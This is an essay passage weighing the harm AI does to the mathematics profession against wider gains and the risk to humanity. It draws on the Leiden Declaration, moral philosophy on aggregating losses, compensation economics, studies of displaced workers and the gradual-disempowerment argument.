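Students learn mathematics by working through a sequence of modest problems. According to the Fields medallists' declaration, which Tao published, supervisors often choose a problem mainly for the skills a student will develop by working on it. If a model can solve the problem in an afternoon, the student has to struggle with something whose answer is easily available, and the published result is no longer evidence of the student's ability. Baker points out that hiring committees have long used a journal's prestige as a proxy for a candidate's quality.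 Editors increasingly agree that journals should judge the mathematics regardless of how much of it came from AI, but nobody has yet worked out who will assess candidates' ability.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* predicts that students and early-career mathematicians will suffer disproportionately. Some students expect this too. Two days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, Ken Ono, who had left academia for the AI company Axiom Math, spoke to about 150 students, postdocs and professors at Berkeley. He warned them that they might be graduating into a profession that no longer existed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that the angry audience interrupted every slide with questions.

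### Is understanding the point of mathematics?

The medallists' main argument is about a loss that would also affect people outside their profession. They call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and they fear that a field could now accumulate solutions while the people in it understand less.

The idea that mathematics exists to produce understanding is older than AI. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with the geometer Bill Thurston's statement that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, "Not theorems, by themselves." Collas (2026) calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work, and thinks that mathematicians who worry about machines producing them are mourning the wrong thing. In the University of Edinburgh's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, Peter Scholze, one of the 25 medallists, says that mathematics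 can thrive only in a community of human mathematicians because its goal is human understanding, and he works out his own ideas without AI.

A correct solution can leave people understanding less than they otherwise would. Bessis gives an example that predates current AI systems. He found what he considers his best theorem on the morning of a conference talk and added it as a remark on his last slide. He had already left academia and founded a start-up, and he never wrote out the proof. He had hoped a young mathematician would develop the theorem into a theory, but he came to think that by claiming the result he had removed anyone's incentive to do so. Tao fears the same effect on a larger scale. In a passage Baker quotes, he explains that mathematicians pose problems mostly because the effort to solve them develops the field, so a premature solution by AI can do net harm.

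Timothy Gowers agrees that people learn a great deal from working on problems they never solve. At about eleven he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but along the way he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which he later understood far better than if a teacher had shown it to him. He still refused to sign the declaration, mainly because he thinks it describes only some mathematicians. In his view, mathematicians range from those who value understanding as a means of solving problems to those who value problems as a means of gaining understanding. He thinks this mixture has been good for the subject, and he does not want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that they have the wrong temperament.

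Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and did not sign either, is a clear case of the first type. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so. For someone like him, AI takes away the goal itself, so the medallists' argument does not address his loss.

Other critics accuse the profession of hypocrisy. In *Disgusted by AI?*, Zibrowius (2026) calls the talk of common understanding and beauty a "feel-good fairy-tale", arguing that mathematicians have always given their highest rewards for proving a theorem first, never for explaining it best. In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, Pachter (2026) agrees that the companies' goals conflict with understanding, but says the mathematical community's goals do too, since it has not nurtured its students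 and ideas with the care the medallists describe.

These critics may well be right about the rewards, but the harm is real whether or not the profession has behaved well. Students still learn something at a university that pays its lecturers only for publications, and they would lose out if it closed. When only people could prove theorems, even mathematicians who raced to be first out of vanity produced proofs that somebody understood. The hypocrisy charge does weaken the medallists' demand that companies change while mathematicians carry on as before. If mathematicians want more understanding, they could start by hiring and promoting people who explain things.

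### A literature with no human readers

In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, published in July 2026, Gowers had already tried to work out which of these losses give outsiders a reason to care. He imagined that AI could solve most problems, check its own proofs, and explain them to anyone in as much detail as they liked. He asked whether mathematicians should resist such a future and began with the obvious reason to do so, that it would take most of the fun out of the subject.

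He finds this reason hard to defend, because it would mean the world doing mathematics the slow way because a tiny fraction of its population enjoys it. He knows what those people would lose, since research has sustained him for forty years. He has twice watched a model take a single attempt to solve a problem he was fond of, and he found it "not particularly pleasant". But he compares the feeling to the one he gets when another person solves such a problem, and nobody thinks other people should stop solving them.

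Gowers's second reason is much stronger. Suppose a pandemic killed every mathematician and nobody else. The books and papers would survive, but no one would know what to do with them, and reviving the tradition would be extremely difficult and take decades. Now suppose nobody dies, but because AI exists, people no longer spend the years it takes to become an expert. After a decade or two, the literature might be vastly larger, with no community that understood it. He thinks we should try very hard to prevent this.

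After the pandemic there would be no one to ask, but in the second case there would be an AI, possibly a very good teacher, and bridges would still stand up because machines would do the sums. Anyone who values mathematics only for its uses could therefore accept the second case, at least while the machines remained available and reliable. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, comes close to this view in a response collected in Proofs and Prompts. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and points out that finding longitude was once a great scientific challenge, but satellites now do it for us and nobody mourns. However, plenty of engineers understand how satellite navigation works, while in Gowers's case nobody understands the mathematics. That is a much larger loss than most people no longer needing to understand it.

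Gowers suggests that mathematicians could prevent harm to their profession by changing what they admire. If one person gets a model to solve a famous problem and another spends months making the solution intelligible, he thinks the second should receive most of the credit. But he doubts this would work, because a later model might write the ideal textbook for each reader. People would then learn mathematics alone, for private satisfaction, and it would no longer be a shared activity.

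Gowers also takes the risk to humanity seriously. Tsimerman gave up research to work on AI safety because he saw little future for the mathematics he liked and feared that AI could kill everyone. He then founded a Mathematical AI Safety Institute and invited Gowers onto its advisory panel. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says he accepted because he did not know how worried he should be, having worried more about climate change until recently. He wants as many people as possible to think about the risk because so much is at stake. He reckons that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives in expectation.

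### Why losses may not simply add up

That calculation, like the earlier ones, adds up different people's potential losses. Some moral philosophers reject this kind of addition, and their well-known line of argument is the most rigorous way to defend a small group facing a large loss.

John Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) imagines that you own a supply of a drug. One stranger needs all of it to survive, and five others need only a fifth each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance. He reasons that each person's death is a loss to that person and that nobody suffers five deaths. In the same way, mild headaches in a thousand people do not add up to one person's migraine.

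Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that we save the five because we care about each of them as much as we care about the one: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Few philosophers now go as far as Taurek, who would flip a coin to decide whom to save. But Parfit's reply is most persuasive when everyone stands to lose the same thing. It is harder to accept that preventing enough headaches could justify letting someone die.

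T. M. Scanlon built a theory around that thought in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject, and that people may reject a principle only because of what it does to individuals, taken one at a time. In one of his examples, a technician named Jones is trapped under equipment in a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. The station could free him by interrupting its broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon says the station must free Jones however many millions are watching, because no viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as his.

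A mathematician who is about to lose her career resembles Jones if other people gain only slightly cheaper software, but not if they stand to lose their lives. Under a rule that compares only the strongest individual complaints, one certain death would outweigh the ruin of every career in the world. People who defend a profession but refuse to add up losses across individuals therefore lose their case against even a small number of certain deaths.

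In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve argues that we should add up only those claims that are serious enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. A smaller claim qualifies if its holder could permissibly put her own interest before the other person's greater one. A person may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. But most people would not blame someone for refusing to lose a leg to save a stranger, so enough lost legs could outweigh a death.

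Losing a career is a borderline case of a harm serious enough to be added up and weighed against deaths. Suppose a government can save either 3,000 lives or 20,000 careers, each worth a fifth of a life. If careers are serious enough, the government should save them, because together they are worth 4,000 lives. Otherwise, it should save the lives, even if it could save only one. It seems plausible that a person needn't give up her life's work to save one stranger, which suggests that careers are serious enough, though the case is weaker for someone who could retrain within a year.

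Voorhoeve accepts an awkward consequence of his rule, that adding a third option can reverse the order of the first two. Millions of lost pay packets might outweigh a thousand lost careers when those are the only two options. But if saving a life were also an option, the pay packets might be too trivial to count, and the careers would then take priority over them. Even so, his rule fits most people's judgements about both Jones and the five strangers, and neither Taurek's coin toss nor unlimited addition fits both.

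### Judging claims before and after the outcome

These examples involve known losses, whereas AI policy mostly shifts risks. Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) shows how much this difference matters with a hypothetical case in which a virus will kill a million children unless the government vaccinates them. One vaccine would save them all but leave every child with a limp for life. The other would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death, independently of the rest, so about a thousand would die.

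Some philosophers, including Frick, judge claims *ex ante*, before the outcome is known, by comparing each child's prospects. They choose the second vaccine, because any parent would accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of death to spare a child a certain limp. Others judge claims *ex post*, by the outcome. They choose the first vaccine, because a thousand children would die under the second, and each would have a far stronger complaint than any child with a limp.

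The same dispute arises over careers. Suppose 100,000 mathematicians each face a 20-percentage-point higher chance of losing their careers unless the government acts, which means 20,000 more lost careers. For the same money, the government could instead prevent a rise of 0.001 percentage points in everyone's risk of death. If losing a career is 0.2 times as bad as dying, each mathematician's claim is worth 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 lives, and each person's claim to greater safety is worth 0.00001 lives. Judged before the outcome is known, the mathematician's claim is 4,000 times as strong.

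What happens afterwards depends on how the deaths would occur. If faulty AI in cars and hospitals killed people separately, about 80,000 would almost certainly die. If the risk came from one event that killed all 8 billion people together, then in 99,999 cases out of 100,000 nobody would die. The ways of comparing claims therefore give different answers, here measured in lives:

| How the government compares claims | 80,000 separate deaths | One event that kills everyone |
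|---|---|---|
| Strongest claim before the outcome | Careers win, 0.04 to 0.00001 | Careers win, 0.04 to 0.00001 |
| Strongest claim in the outcome, multiplied by the chance that anyone has it | Deaths win, 1 to 0.2 | Careers win, 0.2 to 0.00001 |
| All claims added up | Deaths win, 80,000 to 4,000 | Deaths win, 80,000 to 4,000 |

For separate deaths, the outcome-based view is better defended. Marc Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue in *Decide As You Would With Full Information!* (2013) that if you know what you would choose once you had all the facts, you should choose it now. The government knows that about 80,000 people will die, but not who they are. It would protect them if it knew, and not knowing is a poor reason to let them die. Frick's vaccine is attractive because every child would want the gamble. In the choice about AI, only the mathematicians would prefer to protect careers, and almost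 none of the people who would die are mathematicians. Frick himself doesn't treat the ex ante comparison as decisive, since he allows that fairness to individuals is one part of morality and that the number of lives may outweigh it.

A single event that kills everyone is a harder case, and it matters most for ranking extinction against careers. A rule that considered only the strongest individual claim and ignored probability would always put preventing a death above saving a career, but it would also require banning air travel, which is certain to kill someone eventually and saves most passengers only time. Once probability counts, protecting careers comes first unless the government also counts how many people would die. Emma Curran reaches a related conclusion in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (2022), arguing that measures against extinction typically answer only very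 weak individual claims, whether one judges them before or after the outcome.

Counting the dead still seems right here. A government that gave the deaths of 8 billion people no more weight than the death of one would be ignoring the main fact about the event, and Voorhoeve's limited addition lets it count them all. Philosophers still dispute how to combine limited addition with risk, so this is a judgement about which view has fewer bad consequences. The size of the risk could also settle the matter. A measure that cut everyone's chance of death by more than four percentage points would give each person a stronger claim than the mathematician's, even when judged before the outcome is known. People who put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent could believe such a measure is possible, so they could reject addition completely and still put extinction first.

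### What standing gives the people affected

All of these methods need an estimate of what a career is worth, and the people who have that career are an obvious source. An official who counted solved problems would have recorded the Navier–Stokes announcement as pure gain. Only someone who knows how students learn, or why a proof nobody can explain is of limited use, would see a loss. This is a reason to consult mathematicians but not to accept whatever they say, because Gowers, Scholze and Zibrowius know the profession equally well and disagree about what it would lose.

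The people who are harmed may also deserve a hearing, even if they have nothing new to say. The Leiden working group complains that mathematicians have a recognised voice in universities and public policy but "no comparable role" in the decisions of companies that are changing their discipline. Those companies use mathematics to advertise and train their models, because a computer can check a formal proof without human help.

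In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 files of mathematics at once. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." It added that an advisory group from which OpenAI claimed legitimacy had told AI companies not to try advanced problems on their internal models.

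This goes too far if it means that a company needs mathematicians' consent. Nobody owns an unsolved problem, and an amateur who solved one would need no one's permission. Gowers makes a similar point about training data, arguing that because mathematicians are delighted when other people learn from their papers, they need a further reason to object when a machine does. People have a stronger claim to be consulted when a company's choices leave them with work to do. Someone has to read the 700 files, referee the papers that build on them, and decide what to teach instead. Those people can reasonably expect a company to ask them about timing and explanation before it publishes.

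It is also unclear who should speak for the profession. The 25 medallists consulted only each other, and they have less reason to fear for their jobs than almost any other mathematician. A doctoral student has more to lose and less access to journalists.

### Why mathematicians and not translators?

Readers may well suspect special pleading. Machines have displaced workers for two centuries, and it may look convenient that some eminent professors came to value human work when their own turn came. On the day the medallists published their declaration, it appeared in French in Le Monde and The Economist ran an article about it, coverage that few translators could arrange.

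The mathematicians anticipated the objection. The Leiden group writes "in solidarity with other research endeavors and creative professions", and encourages mathematicians to support colleagues elsewhere who face similar challenges. Howlett reports that both the medallists and the Association for Human Mathematics regard mathematics as a test case for everyone else. Some mathematicians have also spoken up about dangers unrelated to their jobs, as the Royal Society Fellows did in the letter that Green introduced.

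This answers the charge that the Leiden group cares only about itself, but its solidarity covers only researchers, artists and other intellectual workers, and leaves out lorry drivers and call-centre staff. Most of its detailed recommendations concern mathematical papers, journals and funding, though a few, such as stronger legal protection for authors, would help other people too.

A fairer test is whether the case also holds for professions other than mathematics. The argument from understanding holds for some of them. Literary translators also have a craft that takes years to learn, that they pass on to younger colleagues, and that could die out even as translations multiplied. The argument applies less well to toll collectors, who may lose their income and workmates but leave no body of knowledge that would be hard to recover. The argument from individual complaints applies to all these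 occupations, and its strength depends on how much each person loses. By that measure, a freelance translator with no savings has a stronger claim than a professor with a permanent post, and anyone who defends the professor on these grounds should be willing to help the translator first.

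## The case for accepting a profession's losses in exchange for wider gains

The software that puts a freelance translator out of work also lets millions of people read letters, manuals and novels they could never have paid her to translate. AI's effects on humanity include benefits like this as well as the risk of catastrophe. Someone can therefore put humanity first without considering extinction, and conclude that a profession should bear its losses because everyone else gains more.

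### What other people gain

Many people want things that mathematics helps to produce, but few outside the field want theorems for their own sake. In *The end of the age of heroes*, published on Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith expects the largest gains to go to scientists who use mathematics as a means to something else. Economists, for example, could concentrate on data and leave the equations to AI. Smith quotes one enthusiast who predicts that science will advance a hundred times faster, but he thinks the figure could be anywhere from one and a half to a hundred. Even at the lower figure, some patients would get a medicine years earlier.

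Smith also concedes that most frontier research in mathematics has little practical use, apart from cryptography and some physics. That weakens the case for rushing to solve famous problems, since patients and shoppers would gain little from the solutions.

The usual reply is that nobody can tell in advance which mathematics will be useful. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, makes this argument in *Math after AI*, published on Windows on Theory. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory or relativity. Today number theory protects private messages, and satellite navigation depends on relativity. Barak also concludes from this history that it would be unwise to remove people from research soon. Uses can take decades to appear, so for a long time nobody could check whether machines had chosen worse questions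 than people would have.

Nguyen, the mathematician at Google DeepMind, tells the medallists in Proofs and Prompts that their objections "will not age well". He points out that mathematicians have changed their minds several times about what counts as a proof. They already accept some arguments thousands of pages long, more than any one person can fully absorb, and routinely use theorems they have never digested. So he sees a machine's formally checked proof as one more tool. He adds that if AI solves a famous problem easily, mathematicians have learned something about the problem.

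This is a good answer to people who object to a proof only because they can't follow it themselves, but a weaker one to Gowers's fear of a literature that nobody understands.

In *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans asks why the medallists greeted the Navier–Stokes solution with sadness. The problem carried a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had never said that a computer couldn't win it. They had already worked on it for decades, so he thinks they should have had most of the side benefits of the search. He recalls no letter of regret when Grigori Perelman, a recluse, solved another of the prize problems alone in 2002.

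Perelman's case supports Gans's argument less than it seems to, because Perelman solved one problem and left thousands for doctoral students to practise on, whereas AI may solve those too. Gans suggests that people can pretend no solution exists and work on a problem anyway, though he admits that they lack the self-control to do this.

### What adapting would involve

Smith doesn't expect mathematicians to lose their jobs. He estimates that academic mathematicians in the United States earn at most $4–5 billion a year in total, about what Americans spend on Halloween sweets, and that most of them are mainly teachers. Society already pays them because it values human understanding of mathematics, and it could afford to continue once AI had made it richer. But they would lose "heroism", his word for knowing that their own rare talent had removed an obstacle for everyone else. Lorry drivers and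 financial advisers never had that chance, he says, and they find meaning in their families, friends and hobbies.

This may console a medallist, but it offers little to a commercial translator, whose clients pay for a translation and don't care whether a human understood the original. It also assumes that universities will keep paying mathematicians even if, as Avigad expects, fewer students want their courses.

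Barak argues that the funding of mathematics has changed before and could change again. Archimedes advised a king, Fermat practised law, and states began to pay for pure research only from the seventeenth century. Barak rejects one proposal for "total opposition to artificial mathematics", under which departments would reserve posts for people who avoid AI. In his view, nobody who cares about the applications of mathematics can ignore what AI discovers.

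Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), both in the mathematics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offer a more detailed plan in *Mathematics of the Future*. They want universities to judge candidates by their talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring as well as their papers. Mathematicians would spend more time interpreting what AI produces, repairing errors in the existing literature and finding better ways to explain it all. Etingof and Gerovitch admit the change comes "at a steep price", especially for people early in their careers, but they see "no button to opt out".

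Nguyen works for a company that develops AI and Barak has worked for another. Their employers had an obvious interest in mathematicians no longer complaining, so readers may suspect that Nguyen and Barak want that too. But Smith, who makes his living as a writer, and Etingof and Gerovitch, who belong to the profession that has to adapt, reach similar conclusions.

### The test economists use

Smith's point that society could easily afford to keep paying mathematicians resembles a test that economists have used since 1939. By then, many economists doubted that anyone could compare one person's satisfaction with another's. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, likened the attempt to taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers, all working on different principles. But almost every reform helps some people and harms others, and economists still wanted to judge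 whether a reform was worthwhile.

Nicholas Kaldor had suggested a way round the difficulty three months earlier, and John Hicks adopted it. Under the *Kaldor–Hicks criterion*, a change is an improvement if the people who gain from it could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off. Kaldor's example, as Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had kept grain expensive in Britain. The repeal harmed landowners but helped everyone who bought bread.

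Suppose AI translation saves 10 million customers $30 a year each, or $300 million altogether, and costs 5,000 translators $40,000 a year each, or $200 million altogether. The customers could cover the translators' entire loss and still be $100 million a year ahead.

| | Each customer | Each translator | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers pay compensation | $10 better off | No change | $100 million better off |
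| Customers pay nothing | $30 better off | $40,000 worse off | $100 million better off |

The change passes the test in both rows because the test requires only that the customers *could* pay. Kaldor thought that whether landowners should receive anything was "a political question" on which economists had no special authority. Hicks urged reformers to specify what compensation would be suitable but did not insist that they always pay it. According to Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999), Vilfredo Pareto, whose work both men built on, had argued in 1894 that compensation should count only if someone carries it out.

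Most people's doubts begin with the second row. Econlib's *When Is a Change a Good Thing?* objects that we can't assume a $100 benefit to one person exactly offsets a $100 cost to another. The test also allows enough $30 savings to outweigh the loss of a livelihood, the kind of adding up that Scanlon rejected in the case of the television viewers. *Harming Irreparably* criticises the test's use in practice, accusing leading economists of promoting financial liberalisation although they knew it would harm many people, often the most vulnerable.

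Defenders of a profession can also use the test to support their case. Full compensation has to leave people as well off as they were before, so it must cover more than lost wages. If each translator loved her work enough to need $70,000 a year to make up for losing it, compensation would cost $350 million. That is more than the $300 million customers would gain, so the change would fail the test. A full calculation for mathematicians would have to put a price on the conversation, teaching and discovery that they say they would miss.

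In 1941, Tibor Scitovsky found that a change can pass the compensation test and that, once the change has happened, undoing it can pass too. This can occur when society ends up with more of one thing and less of another, as AI might bring more theorems and less understanding. He proposed accepting a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails.

### Do the losers recover?

If people who lose their careers quickly find equally good ones, compensating them would cost little, and it would matter less whether anyone did. Economists have studied how people who lost their careers fared before modern AI.

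In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) used official records of quarterly pay to follow workers in Pennsylvania from 1974 to 1986. Among workers who had been with one employer since at least 1974, they compared 9,568 who left between 1980 and 1986 with 14,028 who stayed. Some of the leavers had probably resigned or performed badly, so the economists looked separately at people who left firms whose workforce had fallen more than 30 per cent below its peak in the late 1970s.

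This last group's pay began to fall about three years before they left. Six years afterwards they still earned about $1,500 a quarter less than they otherwise would have, a loss equal to 25 per cent of their former pay. They had recovered very little since the third year. Manufacturing workers who found another job in the same narrow industry lost 20 per cent, and those who left manufacturing lost 38 per cent. The average loss could be larger, since the study excluded anyone who went a whole calendar year without wages.

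These were mass layoffs of all kinds, many during a severe recession, so the figures measure how much workers lose when a long-held job ends for any reason. Later research supports the general finding. *Choosing a control group for displaced workers* (2016) cites studies in which the losses lasted as long as 20 years.

The history of American telephone operators is closer to the case of AI, because a machine took over almost the whole job. In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for women. Over the next 20 years AT&T, the dominant telephone company, installed automatic exchanges across more than half of the country's network, usually switching a smaller city all at once. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the differences in timing to measure the effects, comparing 261 smaller cities that had switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that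 had not. They used family-tree records to follow individual operators from one census to the next, even when the women had married and changed their names.

As soon as a city automated the work, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent. Ten years later, women who had been over 25 and already working as operators at the time were about 7 percentage points less likely to have a job than similar operators in other cities. Among existing operators of all ages who were still working, automation raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paid occupation by about 10 percentage points.

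Younger women who started looking for work after the switch did much better. They were as likely to have a job as young women elsewhere, because offices hired more typists and secretaries and restaurants hired more waitresses. The economists found no clear fall in wages either, though their data can't rule out a change of 10 per cent in either direction.

On this evidence, people planning to enter a profession adapt much better than those already established in it. A student who has not yet begun a doctorate can choose another subject, but a 45-year-old specialist may never recover what she loses. Reassuring her that "the economy adjusts" is therefore misleading, since people half her age may do most of the adjusting.

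The operators' story should also make us cautious about the customers' gains. AT&T usually raised its charges when a city switched to dialling, citing its investment in the new equipment. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year. AT&T could cut its costs without making calls cheaper, and an AI company with few competitors could do the same.

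### If many occupations are hit at once

Telephone operators made up only about 2 per cent of employment among the young women in the study. If automation had also taken over office and restaurant work, those women would have had far fewer other jobs to move into. Offices and restaurants can absorb people from a shrinking occupation only if they are hiring, and Feigenbaum and Gross found that employment did fall after automation in the cities where the Great Depression began most severely.

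AI could create a similar shortage of alternatives without a depression, because one general system can do parts of many different jobs. Etingof and Gerovitch reassure young mathematicians that people with doctorates in mathematics have always found good work outside universities. But much of that work is in software and finance, and they also say that professionals in every field now face the same questions. A mathematician who loses her post in the same year as thousands of programmers and analysts will have to compete with them for the remaining jobs.

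Compensation also becomes harder as the number of losers grows. By Smith's figures, Americans could pay all their academic mathematicians for less than $15 a year per American. Supporting half the workforce would cost more and would probably require heavy taxes on the owners of AI. The winners might still be able to pay, but they would have much more reason to resist.

However, companies may adopt AI more slowly than its abilities allow. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross report that AT&T took nearly a century to automate its operators' work, because almost everything else the company did depended on how the operators worked. A delay like that would let many people retire or retrain. Mathematicians are less likely to get such a delay, since anyone can read a proof as soon as a company publishes it. AI also went from solving six of ten research problems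 in February 2026 to solving Navier–Stokes in September.

### Speed or caution?

People who defend AI for its benefits and people who fear extinction can both claim to put humanity above any profession, but they may disagree about how fast to go. If AI will bring new medicines, patients whom those medicines would have saved will die during each year of delay. If AI might kill everyone, a year of delay gives researchers time to make it safer. They may need a lot of time. A forum post, *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, judges, admittedly roughly, that three times the work of the past two decades would not come close to solving the problem of misaligned AI.

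Suppose a one-year pause would delay medicines that save a million lives a year. With 8 billion people alive, it would save more lives than it cost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than

1,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.000125,

or 0.0125 percentage points. Someone who thinks the pause would cut the risk by 0.1 points should want it, because it would save 8 million expected lives. Someone who thinks it would cut the risk by only 0.001 points should oppose it, because it would save only 80,000. These two people could agree completely about the value of a life and the promise of AI medicine.

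The Kaldor–Hicks criterion doesn't resolve their disagreement. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. An economist could include the risk of extinction in the calculation beforehand, but the answer would again depend on how much the pause lowered that risk.

The conflict would be milder if governments could speed up useful AI and slow down dangerous AI. Software that only checks proofs is unlikely to cause deaths. But a company that trains one general model for many tasks can't easily make it better at mathematics without also making it better at carrying out cyberattacks, the kind of ability the Royal Society Fellows feared AI would gain.

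Etingof and Gerovitch think mathematicians are unlikely to slow AI down much, which is a good reason for mathematics departments to prepare for it. But governments have powers that departments lack, so this gives them little reason to give up. On a panel reported by Physics World, Maia Fraser of the University of Ottawa worried that some changes would happen by default before anyone had considered whether people wanted them.

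Barak combines parts of both views. He wants mathematicians to work with AI and hopes it will help society flourish, but he also warns that they face "many greater risks" from it than the damage to their profession. Someone who agreed with him could urge mathematicians to give up their old ways of working and still ask governments to slow AI companies down.

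## The case that harm to professions and risk to humanity are one problem

Some researchers think that harm to professions and risk to humanity, which the arguments so far treat as separate, belong together. They give three different reasons. The same causes may produce both. The loss of work may itself lead to catastrophe if it spreads far enough. And what happens in a profession such as mathematics may be evidence of how dangerous AI is becoming. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, changes in mathematics could be evidence of the danger without causing it.

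If losing work leads to catastrophe, people who put humanity first have a reason to protect jobs even if they care little about the workers. But if harm to professions and risk to humanity only share a cause, people still have to choose between them whenever a remedy helps with only one.

### Shared causes

AI companies compete to release the most capable model, and each is afraid of falling behind. This gives them a reason to announce proofs before anyone has digested them, which is what the Fields medallists complain about, and to train stronger models before anyone knows how to control them, which is closer to what the Royal Society Fellows fear. The models are also general, so one that translates a manual may help someone break into a computer.

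Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, described two communities of researchers. One worked on immediate problems such as privacy and biased algorithms, and the other on the possibility of AI with broad superhuman abilities. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh thought it a mistake to treat these subjects as disconnected. Policies and working relationships built around today's problems could affect what happens much later, and people working on today's problems could use the other community's forecasts. For example, a government that learns to inspect hiring software will already have inspectors when it needs to check more dangerous systems.

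A year later, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four separate matters: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Biased software that companies already use could entrench inequality for generations, so a current system can have long-term effects.

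The labels also lead people to talk past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the danger now.

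Sætra and Danaher (2023) want people to treat both kinds of risk as a well-run company would, in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*. A chemical manufacturer may face toxic spills this year and a threat to its whole business model in the longer term. Its managers estimate how likely and how harmful each risk is, rather than argue about which one is real. They then decide whether to tolerate each risk, reduce it, pass it on to someone else or stop the activity that causes it.

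This is sensible advice, but the manufacturer has two problems, because it could repair every leaking tank and still go bankrupt. Cars cause both crashes and air pollution, and having fewer cars would reduce both, but seat belts don't reduce pollution. Similarly, paying displaced translators wouldn't stop a terrorist from designing a virus, and training a model to refuse to help him wouldn't save translators' jobs.

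Because the two problems share causes, the two camps have a reason to cooperate on some measures, such as slowing the race between companies, even though their concerns are not the same. *Bridging the gap* calls this kind of cooperation an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal term for people supporting the same policy for different reasons.

Sætra and Danaher admit that some critics see talk of extinction as a political manoeuvre and are unlikely to fill in a table of risks with people they distrust. Others would cooperate on their own terms. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), but want the debate to focus on who is accountable for AI systems and spend less time on superintelligence.

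### How losing work could mean losing influence

The legal scholar Ryan Calo criticised the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, replying that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by making trends such as inequality worse. He meant this as a reason to talk about present harms, but it is also a claim about how a catastrophe could happen. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed version of that claim. Gradual disempowerment is humanity's slow loss of influence as AI replaces human labour and judgement in institutions. It doesn't require any AI to rebel or any sudden leap in ability.

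Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee to illustrate how the economy works now. You can buy one because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply it in exchange for money, which you probably earned by doing something that other people wanted. The economy meets people's needs partly because it depends on their work.

1. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they depend on people's work. It is easy to overlook how much their dependence on work matters, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.
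2. AI comes to do more of this work better and more cheaply. A company that keeps its human staff loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on people falls behind its rivals.
3. Workers' share of income shrinks. In the United States it has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. When people have relatively less to spend, companies have less reason to make what they want.
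4. Governments collect more tax from AI profits and less from workers, so they lose a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them. AI also replaces soldiers, police officers and officials, who could once refuse an order.
5. Each of these losses makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more.
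6. In the end, people can no longer change course, even if each AI system does what its user asks.

The closest existing example is the *rentier state*, which is funded by income such as oil revenue. Because it hardly taxes its citizens, it can ignore most of them, and it uses that income to keep the elite and the army loyal.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative* disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may grow richer, but AI systems make most of the decisions. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if everyone's basic needs are met.

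If this argument is right, harm to professions on a large enough scale helps cause the catastrophe. But this gives little support to any single profession. American workers earn roughly $18 trillion a year, and Noah Smith estimates that academic mathematicians earn at most $4–5 billion of it, or about one dollar in 4,000. If all of them lost their jobs, American workers as a whole would have almost as much economic influence as before.

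Anyone who wants to protect jobs in order to preserve human influence should probably start with armies, police forces and courts, rather than with the occupations that have complained most eloquently. A soldier who can refuse to fire on a crowd limits what a government can do, and so does a tax official who can leak a document. A literary translator has much less of this power, however much she would lose if AI replaced her.

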